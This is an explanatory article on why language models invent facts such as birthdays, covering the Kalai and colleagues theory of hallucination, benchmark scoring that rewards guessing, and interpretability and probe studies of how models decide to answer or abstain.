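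Anthropic reports results for whole answers to factual questions that a model has to answer from memory. It found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net score. If the net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as the name suggests, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. F1@K requires a lower chance of being right when an answer is below its target. This reading of the net score would also mean that the extra answers Mythos 5.1 gave were wrong slightly more often than right.

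## Birthdays: why facts seen once in training are guessed

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai, telling it to give a day and month only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang open their theory of hallucination with this example. OpenAI, which employed three of the four, released the theory in September 2025. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that pretraining leaves a model guessing at facts like birthdays, and that the usual way of grading models gives developers little reason to stop the guessing.

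### Patterns and one-off facts

A model can spell correctly in a new sentence because spelling follows rules it can learn from millions of other sentences. The structure of a biography also follows rules. Birthdays don't, so learning a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict Marta Ellingsen's. OpenAI compares this to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the photographs were labeled with each pet's birthday instead, no program could learn to predict the birthday of a pet it hadn't seen.

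Many details in a biography are partly predictable. If Ellingsen published a catalogue in the 1920s, she was probably born in the second half of the nineteenth century, and a Norwegian botanist of that period may well have studied in Norway. A model can get these details roughly right without having stored anything about her, so it can write a fluent and mostly correct account that gives the wrong day of birth.

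### Why writing is at least as hard as judging

The proof connects writing to an apparently easier task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can be turned into a judge for this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The judge accepts a statement if its probability is above a cutoff, set at 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

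err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the source text that does.

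The factor of 2 comes from examining the judge's two possible mistakes. The judge accepts a false statement only when the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error.

The other mistake is to reject true statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 30% of the source text, and so 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, 30% of its own output also falls below the cutoff. Each true statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. That is a very small share, and the rest of the 30% is false.

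If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model with no other information about it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct ones that make up half the test. Its error rate is therefore 50%. The formula then gives a lower bound of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, on the share of the model's answers that will be wrong. This matches the error rate of a random guess among 365 dates, which is also 99.7%.

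### Estimating what the training text left out

Calculating an overall error rate requires an estimate of how often a model will encounter a birthday that was missing from its training text. Missing facts can't be counted directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their frequency from the number of facts that appear exactly once. Many names that appear only once suggest that many others have yet to appear. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people who appear only once, the chance that the next statement will be about someone new is roughly 200/1,000, or 20%.

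A pretrained model imitates its source, so about 20% of its birthday statements will concern people it has no date for, and nearly all of those will be wrong. In the full version of the result, sr is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is an approximation for very large collections. Even with perfect calibration, the formula guarantees only about 8% for a million examples, and 18% for a hundred million.

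The 20% is a share of mentions, not people. If Einstein's birthday appeared 800 times and 200 other people's once each, the rate would still be 20%, although all but one of the 201 people appeared only once. The result assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect far more errors.

The errors the theory counts are on facts the model never saw in training, not on facts it saw once. The once-seen facts only indicate how many unseen facts there are. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that remembers every birthday it has seen, even once, and guesses the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the theory's minimum. A real model that fails to store some once-seen birthdays will guess at those too, and make more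 errors.

### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination where these assumptions fail. The theory also assumes that each answer is a random choice, unrelated to anything else, and there is probably less hallucination where this assumption fails. It suits the day of a birthday but not the year, since a person's career gives clues to the year.

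The result assumes that the model is calibrated, which pretraining encourages. If the model's probabilities above the cutoff were all too high or too low, scaling them by a constant would improve its predictions, so pretraining tends to correct them. Later training can undo this correction. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

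Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a similar minimum, based on facts seen only once in training, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their version didn't include questions or the option to say "I don't know". The later theory adds both. They also warned that their result didn't make hallucination inevitable.

The theory doesn't fully explain invented references. Authors, universities and indexes all publicise papers, so Kalai and Vempala expected most titles to appear several times in training text, and they found no statistical reason for models to invent them. They suggested that a model might lack the capacity to store them all. Partly correct references may have a further explanation. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 reproduced titles far more reliably than page numbers. A title may appear a hundred times in the training text and the page numbers only once, so appearances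 should be counted for each detail rather than for the paper as a whole.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that miscalibration alone does not let a model escape the minimum, even though the minimum falls as miscalibration rises. They measure how much probability a model gives to statements that were not in its training text, and prove that a model which makes such statements will, with high probability, make false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps saying new things. They assume that true statements are rare and that a model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic.

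### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained very simple models, which choose each word or name from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the error rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The error rate stayed below the share of once-seen facts because miscalibration, which is subtracted from that share in the theory, also rose.

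They then trained four small language models on made-up biographies, each with a name and six details such as a birth date, a college and an employer. The models again made fewer errors when a smaller share of the biographies appeared only once in training. Miao and Kearns also lowered the error rate without changing that share, by repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This made the model overconfident about those facts and more likely to write about them. For one model, T5-Small, errors fell by roughly 40%.

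The remedy may not work for chatbots. Late repetition made two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current models, worse. Repetition early in training reduced their errors, but only by 8–10%. A model trained this way may also keep returning to the repeated facts. The general relationship between once-seen facts and errors held throughout, but the test was not entirely independent because Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal PNAS.

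### Models that can abstain or search

The theory counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, so it doesn't rule out a model that never makes a mistake. OpenAI describes one that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This model is a badly calibrated imitator of ordinary text, and the minimum error rate doesn't apply to it. OpenAI therefore says that hallucinations are inevitable only for models with no training beyond pretraining.

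Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough to stop the guessing. A calibrated model learns how often writers decline to answer, but writers decline when they lack a fact, not when the model lacks it. In the supplement's construction, when the model is asked about a person it has never seen, it declines as often as writers do and guesses the rest of the time.

The minimum applies to a model whose only information is its training text, not to one that finds the birthday by searching the web. But some birthdays are not on any web page, and for those the model still has to guess or admit that it doesn't know.

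### What a guess earns

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess never scores less than "I don't know", and it scores more on average if it has any chance of being right. A model that guessed "10 September" for 3,650 unknown birthdays would get ten right on average, while one that answered "I don't know" every time would score zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

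p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means that a wrong answer costs 1 point, while 75% makes it 3 and 90% makes it 9. (OpenAI's 2025 version misprints the 3 as 2.) At a threshold of 50%, the model that guessed 3,650 birthdays would expect to end up 3,630 points below zero.

Now suppose an AI is tested on when Marta Ellingsen was born, and its chances of being right are the same as before, 18% for the full date and 90% for the year. The table shows the expected scores.

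| Answer | Right or wrong only | Wrong costs 1 | Wrong costs 3 | Wrong costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 May 1884" | 0.18 | −0.64 | −2.28 | −7.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "In 1884", if the grader treats it as no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "In 1884", if the grader treats it as wrong | 0 | −1 | −3 | −9 |
| "In 1884", if the grader accepts a true year | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

When answers are graded only as right or wrong and the full date is required, an invented date is the only answer that can score any points. The penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to invent a date but adds no incentive to give just the year. At best, "in 1884" scores the same as not answering, and under a strict grader it scores lower than any other answer in the table. The reader could therefore miss out on a year that was 90% likely to be right.

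OpenAI's 2025 version contrasts an overconfident "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", and Kalai and colleagues criticise tests that give no credit for leaving out dubious details. But their calculations include only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If DeepSeek-V3 had said that Kalai was born in autumn, it would have been right, but an exact-match grader would have given it no credit. If coarser answers earned full credit, a model that knew the exact date would score no higher for giving it. Some experiments have therefore used partial credit.

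### Guessing on SimpleQA

Tests of OpenAI's own models show how much the grading rule matters. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first unchanged and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
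| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini answered more of the ordinary questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −56.2. Both scores are lower than the zero a model would get by answering nothing.

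When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Only about 9% of the additional answers were therefore right, which suggests that there was good reason to leave those questions unanswered.

In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues tried to reduce errors by having a model answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. They also ran the test with a scoring rule in each question that offered half credit for abstaining. This creates the same incentive as deducting a point for each wrong answer, and the table shows the scores with that deduction.

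| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with rule stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when wrong answers lost a point. It also helped when the researchers deducted the point without telling the models, so the scoring makes the check worthwhile even if the question doesn't include the rule. Stating the rule in the question also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

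Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when only right answers earned credit. For that case, however, they replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The result therefore doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy, and abstaining can't do so, because an abstention earns no credit.

### Whether benchmarks shape the models

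The incentive explains invented details only if developers respond to it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Google, OpenAI and others publish results on several of the ten when they release models.

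This shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects training. Kalai and colleagues say that developers choose data, designs and methods with these scores in mind, which is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released GPT-5-mini even though the model was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, so a developer will sometimes accept a lower score.

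Most of the ten benchmarks that are supposed to encourage invented details test mathematics, programming, reasoning or multiple-choice knowledge. Guessing between options A and D is different from inventing a date, and models often add birthdays to biographies without being asked for them. Models that learn to guess on benchmarks may also guess in open-ended writing, but neither SimpleQA experiment tests this.

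### An old remedy and its critics

Examiners have long penalised wrong answers to discourage guessing, as in India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Engineers have studied the trade-off between errors and refusals since at least 1970. OpenAI acknowledges that the idea is not new. It proposes writing the penalty into the question and changing the main benchmarks, instead of adding more specialised hallucination tests that few people look at.

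Some developers already report scores that penalize wrong answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. They consider this better than plain accuracy but not right for every purpose, since a mistake about a lift's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym. A test can avoid that problem by stating a threshold in each question, but ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use.

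The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* supports the change but doubts that companies will make it, because they compete on the current scores and new ones would expose their products' faults. A reader commenting on the article accuses OpenAI of blaming the tests for a fault in the technology. The accusation is only partly fair, since the theory holds that guessing starts in pretraining and persists because of the tests.

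The Algorithmic Bridge raises a more serious objection about questions unlike anything in the training text. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon can't operate on a boy because he is her son. When the question instead says that the boy's mother has died, so the surgeon is his father, models have still answered that the surgeon is his mother, or said something stranger. Even a large penalty for wrong answers gives a model no reason to say "I don't know" if it doesn't detect its mistake.

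OpenAI also lists unfamiliar questions as a cause of error, and argues that a model can detect its limits without having the answers. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply respond that it can't answer when asked a question in Māori. This is harder for a model that has learned some Māori, because it has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

In the SimpleQA experiment, most of the four models abstained more often when they were told that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% credit, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. But without the consistency check, all four still scored below zero on the penalty scale, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

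## Familiar names with unknown details: what happens inside the model

A penalty for wrong answers can reduce guessing only if the model's internal activity differs between details it has stored and details it is making up. Researchers can look for this difference directly by recording and altering that activity while the model answers. They have found clear signals that a name is familiar, but much weaker signals that a particular fact about it is right.

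### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question

The Anthropic researchers who found Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing rhymes in advance also studied what makes it answer a question or decline to. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They traced how these features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced its next word.

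One test used Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Features related to sport made it more likely to name one, but "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features get input from other features that are active in any chat. Declining therefore seems to be the default in a chat, and the model answers only when something switches that default off.

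Michael Jordan's name activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features' activity. When they boosted the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave a word such as "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

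This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed those known-name and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

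The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name without checking whether it had stored a paper by him. Something similar may explain many invented details, since a model can write a largely correct biography only of someone it has information about. If it has stored a link between Marta Ellingsen and mosses, her name is familiar, and the signal that might have made it decline to answer is probably already off when it reaches her birthday.

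The researchers concluded that they had found only part of this mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the other interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity. The researchers' explanation of the Karpathy error is also based on only one question to an older model.

### Recognising a name and declining to answer

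In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. One feature responded to known names such as *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to made-up ones such as *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

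The researchers found both features in a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained. They then altered the same features in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature greatly reduced refusals. The model therefore seems to learn to recognize names during pretraining, and later training seems to connect that recognition to declining. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

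A model can recognise names without ever declining to answer questions about them. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. In all four model families, a probe (a small classifier that reads internal activity) could separate real names from invented ones before the model wrote a word. But only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer on its own. Qwen3-14B answered confidently about obscure subjects, and a strict grader judged only 16% of its answers correct even for the best-known tenth of the names.

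Brzezinka also shifted Gemma-4-12B's activity along the line that separates familiar from unfamiliar names. Shifting it towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way cut refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero. Gemma's refusals can thus be controlled through familiarity, but most of the other models did not refuse at all.

Recognizing a fake name can even push a model towards inventing an answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a pattern of activity that perfectly separated fake names from real ones in questions such as one about the capital of Norlandia, a made-up country. The pattern made words such as "fictional" less likely and "The", a typical opening for an invented answer, more likely.

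Other research raises doubts about whether declining is the default in every model. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight models answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that left out the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of a refusal. The answer word scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

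A model processes text in a series of layers. Nguyen and colleagues found that the parts that promote an answer acted in earlier layers, while the parts that promote a refusal acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A small program that read these parts chose correctly between answering and refusing 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. The models therefore contained information about whether to answer, but it had too little influence on the outcome.

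This differs from Anthropic's account, in which the model refuses by default and recognizing a name turns the refusal off. The two may be compatible, because many of these unanswerable questions don't depend on an unfamiliar name. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that in either case an invented answer may have no internal marker of its own. A search through 32,768 features found one that produces the opening word of a refusal, but nothing comparable for wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topic and phrasing.

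### A wrong place or a true generality

A model that recognises its lack of information could also give a less specific answer. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested whether models have the internal signals this would require. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs but assert only what they have grounds for. When a speaker can't do both, the natural solution is to be less specific. Someone who has only vaguely heard of the cyclist Allan Peiper can say he comes from Australia without naming Victoria, the state where he was born.

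The researchers took about 4,500 facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata and turned them into unfinished sentences. The facts covered eight relations:

- where a person was born
- where a person died
- where a company was founded
- where a company has its headquarters
- which network first aired a programme
- which company owns a product
- what kind of music someone plays
- what position a player plays in

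Each sentence came in three lengths. The shortest was "Allan Peiper was born in", and the longest began with a sentence or two of introduction. Another model, Gemma 4, removed clues such as "Australian" and wrote ten vaguer endings for each fact, such as "a region in his country". It also made up names that suggested a similar background to replace the real ones.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models were trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could count how often a sample of the names appeared in it. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the main part of the collection, depending on the relation, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

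A probe then used the activity at the end of each name to predict whether the name was real. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect probe scores 100%. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probe scored above 90%. It worked best on layers just before the middle of the model. It scored lowest on people's places of birth and death, possibly because more of the invented names in that group happened to occur in the Pile.

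Another probe read the activity just before the ending and predicted whether the model would write something specific, such as "Victoria", or something general. It did no better than chance in the early layers but scored highly in later ones, and it worked better on the 12-billion-parameter model than on one with 1.4 billion. The model's activity therefore indicates how specific the ending will be before the model starts writing it.

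These signals had little visible effect on what the models wrote. The researchers had the same two models finish the sentences, and used a third model to judge whether each ending was specific and whether it followed from the correct answer. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87% of specificity judgements and 94% of correctness judgements. Both models overwhelmingly wrote specific endings for both real and invented names. These endings were often correct for real names, but no specific ending could be correct for someone who doesn't exist.

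A model might give a wrong specific ending because it happens to begin one and then has to finish it. To rule that out, Srinivas and colleagues gave the models complete endings and measured surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns the words a lower probability. In the smallest models, correct general endings had lower surprisal than wrong specific ones. The larger models showed the opposite pattern, and the difference grew when the sentence had a longer introduction.

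Pythia models have only been through pretraining. They were not trained on developers' example answers or human ratings, so neither could have caused their preference for a specific ending. Later training may strengthen or weaken the preference, but this experiment can't show which.

Srinivas and colleagues suggest that models prefer specific endings because people usually write encyclopedias and news to inform readers. Few writers who begin "Allan Peiper was born in" continue with "a region in his country". A larger model imitates its training text more closely, so it would copy this habit more closely.

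The comparison of endings has weaknesses, however. Some of the general endings were odd, such as "his birthplace" after "was born in", which is true of everyone. A model may give that ending a low probability because people rarely write it, not because the model is biased towards detail. Averaging the surprisal over an ending's tokens may also favour names made of several tokens, since "Francisco" is predictable after "San". A fairer test would compare "Australia" with the wrong Australian state. The endings that the models wrote themselves are better evidence, because the researchers didn't supply the wording.

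### Checking each detail as it appears

A probe that reads only the name can't distinguish a correct birthplace from an invented birthday in the same biography. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. The researchers looked for invented names, dates, citations and similar details, which are easier to locate in a text than whole claims.

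To get training examples, the researchers used the LongFact prompts and a new set about ten times as large, which included questions about famous people, requests for references and questions about court cases. Like LongFact's, the new prompts asked for as much detail as possible, which makes invention more likely. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail in the answers and marked it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers treated details with either of the last two labels as invented, so some true but obscure details must have been mislabeled.

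The researchers checked the labels in two ways. A person who researched 50 of the details agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of the errors but also rejected 16% of the details they had left unchanged. They therefore trained the probes on imperfect labels and had to test them on similar ones.

The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one late layer and converts it into a probability that the current token belongs to an invented detail. Only part of a marked phrase may be wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie only in the final digits. Training therefore increasingly rewarded the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in an invented phrase and low scores to all the tokens in a supported one. A stronger version also trains adapters, which are small adjustments to the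 model's earlier layers.

The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The uncertainty measures are based on either the model's next-token probabilities or how much several sampled continuations differ in meaning.

| Text | Best uncertainty measure | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to LongFact prompts | 71% | 87% | 90% |
| Long medical answers | 65% | 87% | 91% |
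| Short trivia answers | 84% | 95% | 98% |
| Mathematics solutions | 79% | 86% | 88% |

The uncertainty measures did worst on long answers, probably because the many ways a model could continue may differ only in topic or phrasing. The result for mathematics is more surprising, because the probes were trained only on factual answers.

A probe with an AUROC of 90% still makes many mistakes. In LongFact answers, the adapter probe caught 72% of invented details when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. In a biography with 40 details, 4 of them invented, it would flag about 3 invented details and 4 genuine ones. That could help an editor decide what to look up first, but a program that deleted every flagged detail would remove more genuine details than invented ones.

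A more complex probe seems to help little at a 10% false alarm rate. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) used a small neural network to read the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B. This raised AUROC on LongFact from 90% to 95%, but the share of invented details caught at that false alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%.

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether probes transfer between models. They gave each of five models answers written by the others, and the reading model's probe usually scored within 2 to 4 points of the writing model's own probe. Probes on larger models did better throughout. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B worked about as well when trained on Llama's answers as on Mistral's own.

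This transfer makes it unlikely that the probes detect only the writing model's uncertainty, because the second model only reads the text. They may detect a conflict with information stored in the second model, or a style that invented details share. Naser's classifier identified many invented references from their wording alone, so style could account for some of the result. The probes transferred less evenly between long and short answers. Those trained on long answers lost less than 5 points on short ones, while those trained on short answers stayed about 10 points behind on long ones.

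### A strong association can be wrong

The signals may show whether a model is recalling something about its subject, not whether what it recalls is true, as Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. If a model writes that he was born there, it is using a real association to give a wrong answer, since he was born in Honolulu. The paper contrasts this with the statement that he studied in Chicago, which it treats as correct. That statement contains the same kind of error, because Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

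The researchers had the models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the answer begins. If this changed the prediction more for a wrong answer than for the average correct one, they classed the wrong answer as an associated error. They called the other wrong answers unassociated errors, such as when a model has nothing stored about a Brenda Johnston and gives "Portland" as her birthplace.

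| Llama-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 7,381 | 1,406 |
| AUROC of the best probe | 93% | 69% |
| AUROC of the answer's probability | 86% | 49% |

The probes could separate unassociated errors from correct answers but were much worse with associated errors. The model's probability for its answer was no better than chance at identifying associated errors. Associated errors made up about 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about most.

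Training a model to decline ran into the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The model then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. That was no higher than its 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had originally answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, its refusal rate for questions that had produced such errors rose only to 33%.

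Part of the difference comes from how the researchers defined the groups. They sorted errors by how much the answer depended on the name, and the probes may pick up that dependence. But associated errors and correct answers also resembled each other internally in other tests that didn't use this definition. The study covered short completions by small models, so it doesn't show how common associated errors are in long answers from current models.

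Claude's answer about Karpathy looks like an associated error, because he and the ImageNet paper are both well known in the same field. An invented birthday is more likely to be an unassociated error, because nothing connects an obscure person to a particular day, and that would make it easier to detect. False quotations assembled from a speaker's known opinions, like those attributed to Scott Shambaugh, might be harder to detect.

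Other studies also found that a model can recognise a subject and still be wrong about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka reports that one measure separated well-known names from obscure real ones in the Polish models tested, with an AUROC of 97% to 100%, but was much less informative about whether an answer would be correct. Ferrando and colleagues searched a Gemma chat model for a feature that distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the model didn't decline to answer, and the best they found scored 73%.

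### What it costs to remove the errors

Yona and colleagues reviewed published tests of how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For realistic factual questions, AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. It averaged 0.79 across one set of 30 combinations of models and tasks, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. At 0.70, the wrong answer in such a pair has the higher confidence about three times in ten.

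AUROC measures how well confidence ranks answers, but it doesn't directly show how many correct answers a model would have to withhold to reduce its errors. Yona and colleagues estimated this with the simulation described earlier, which used a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With 1,000 questions, the model would start with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. After withholding the answers it was least confident in, it would have 360 right and 50 wrong.

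The 5% is a share of all 1,000 questions, including those the model no longer answers. Of the 410 answers it still gives, about 12% are wrong. Under Yona and colleagues' formulas for the simulated confidence scores, reducing the error rate among the remaining answers to 5% would mean withholding about 97% of the correct ones.

With a better signal, fewer correct answers are lost. Yona and colleagues estimate that meeting the original target would mean losing about 28% of correct answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and less than 5% only at 0.95 or above. They consider an AUROC that high far beyond what any method has achieved on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

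Obeso and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a real model. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer SimpleQA questions and replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's probe score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but thresholds low enough to reduce errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

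Some researchers believe that models represent whether a statement is true and that better probes will read it. Yona and colleagues accept that this could ease the tradeoff between removing errors and keeping right answers, but they doubt that one such representation covers every obscure fact. The adapter probe's 98% on trivia is above Yona and colleagues' 0.95 mark, but those questions mostly concern well-known facts. On SimpleQA's harder questions, the same kind of probe still either left many errors in or lost many right answers.

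## What example answers and human ratings teach about detail

The Pythia models had a preference for specific endings after pretraining alone, and post-training could strengthen or weaken it. The example answers that a model imitates may contain facts it hasn't stored, and the people who rate its answers may prefer precise ones without checking them.

### Imitating answers the model couldn't have written

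Suppose a developer trains a model on an example biography that gives Marta Ellingsen's birthday as 12 August 1884. The writer looked up the date, but it wasn't in the model's earlier training data. Training on the example makes the date more likely to appear in the model's answer. The model could memorise the date, which takes many repetitions. It could also learn to include a full date in any biography of an unfamiliar person, which helps with every such example.

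*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such examples. The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S a large set of short factual questions, collected 170 answers to each, and called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong. They then trained the model on equal-sized sets of examples with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

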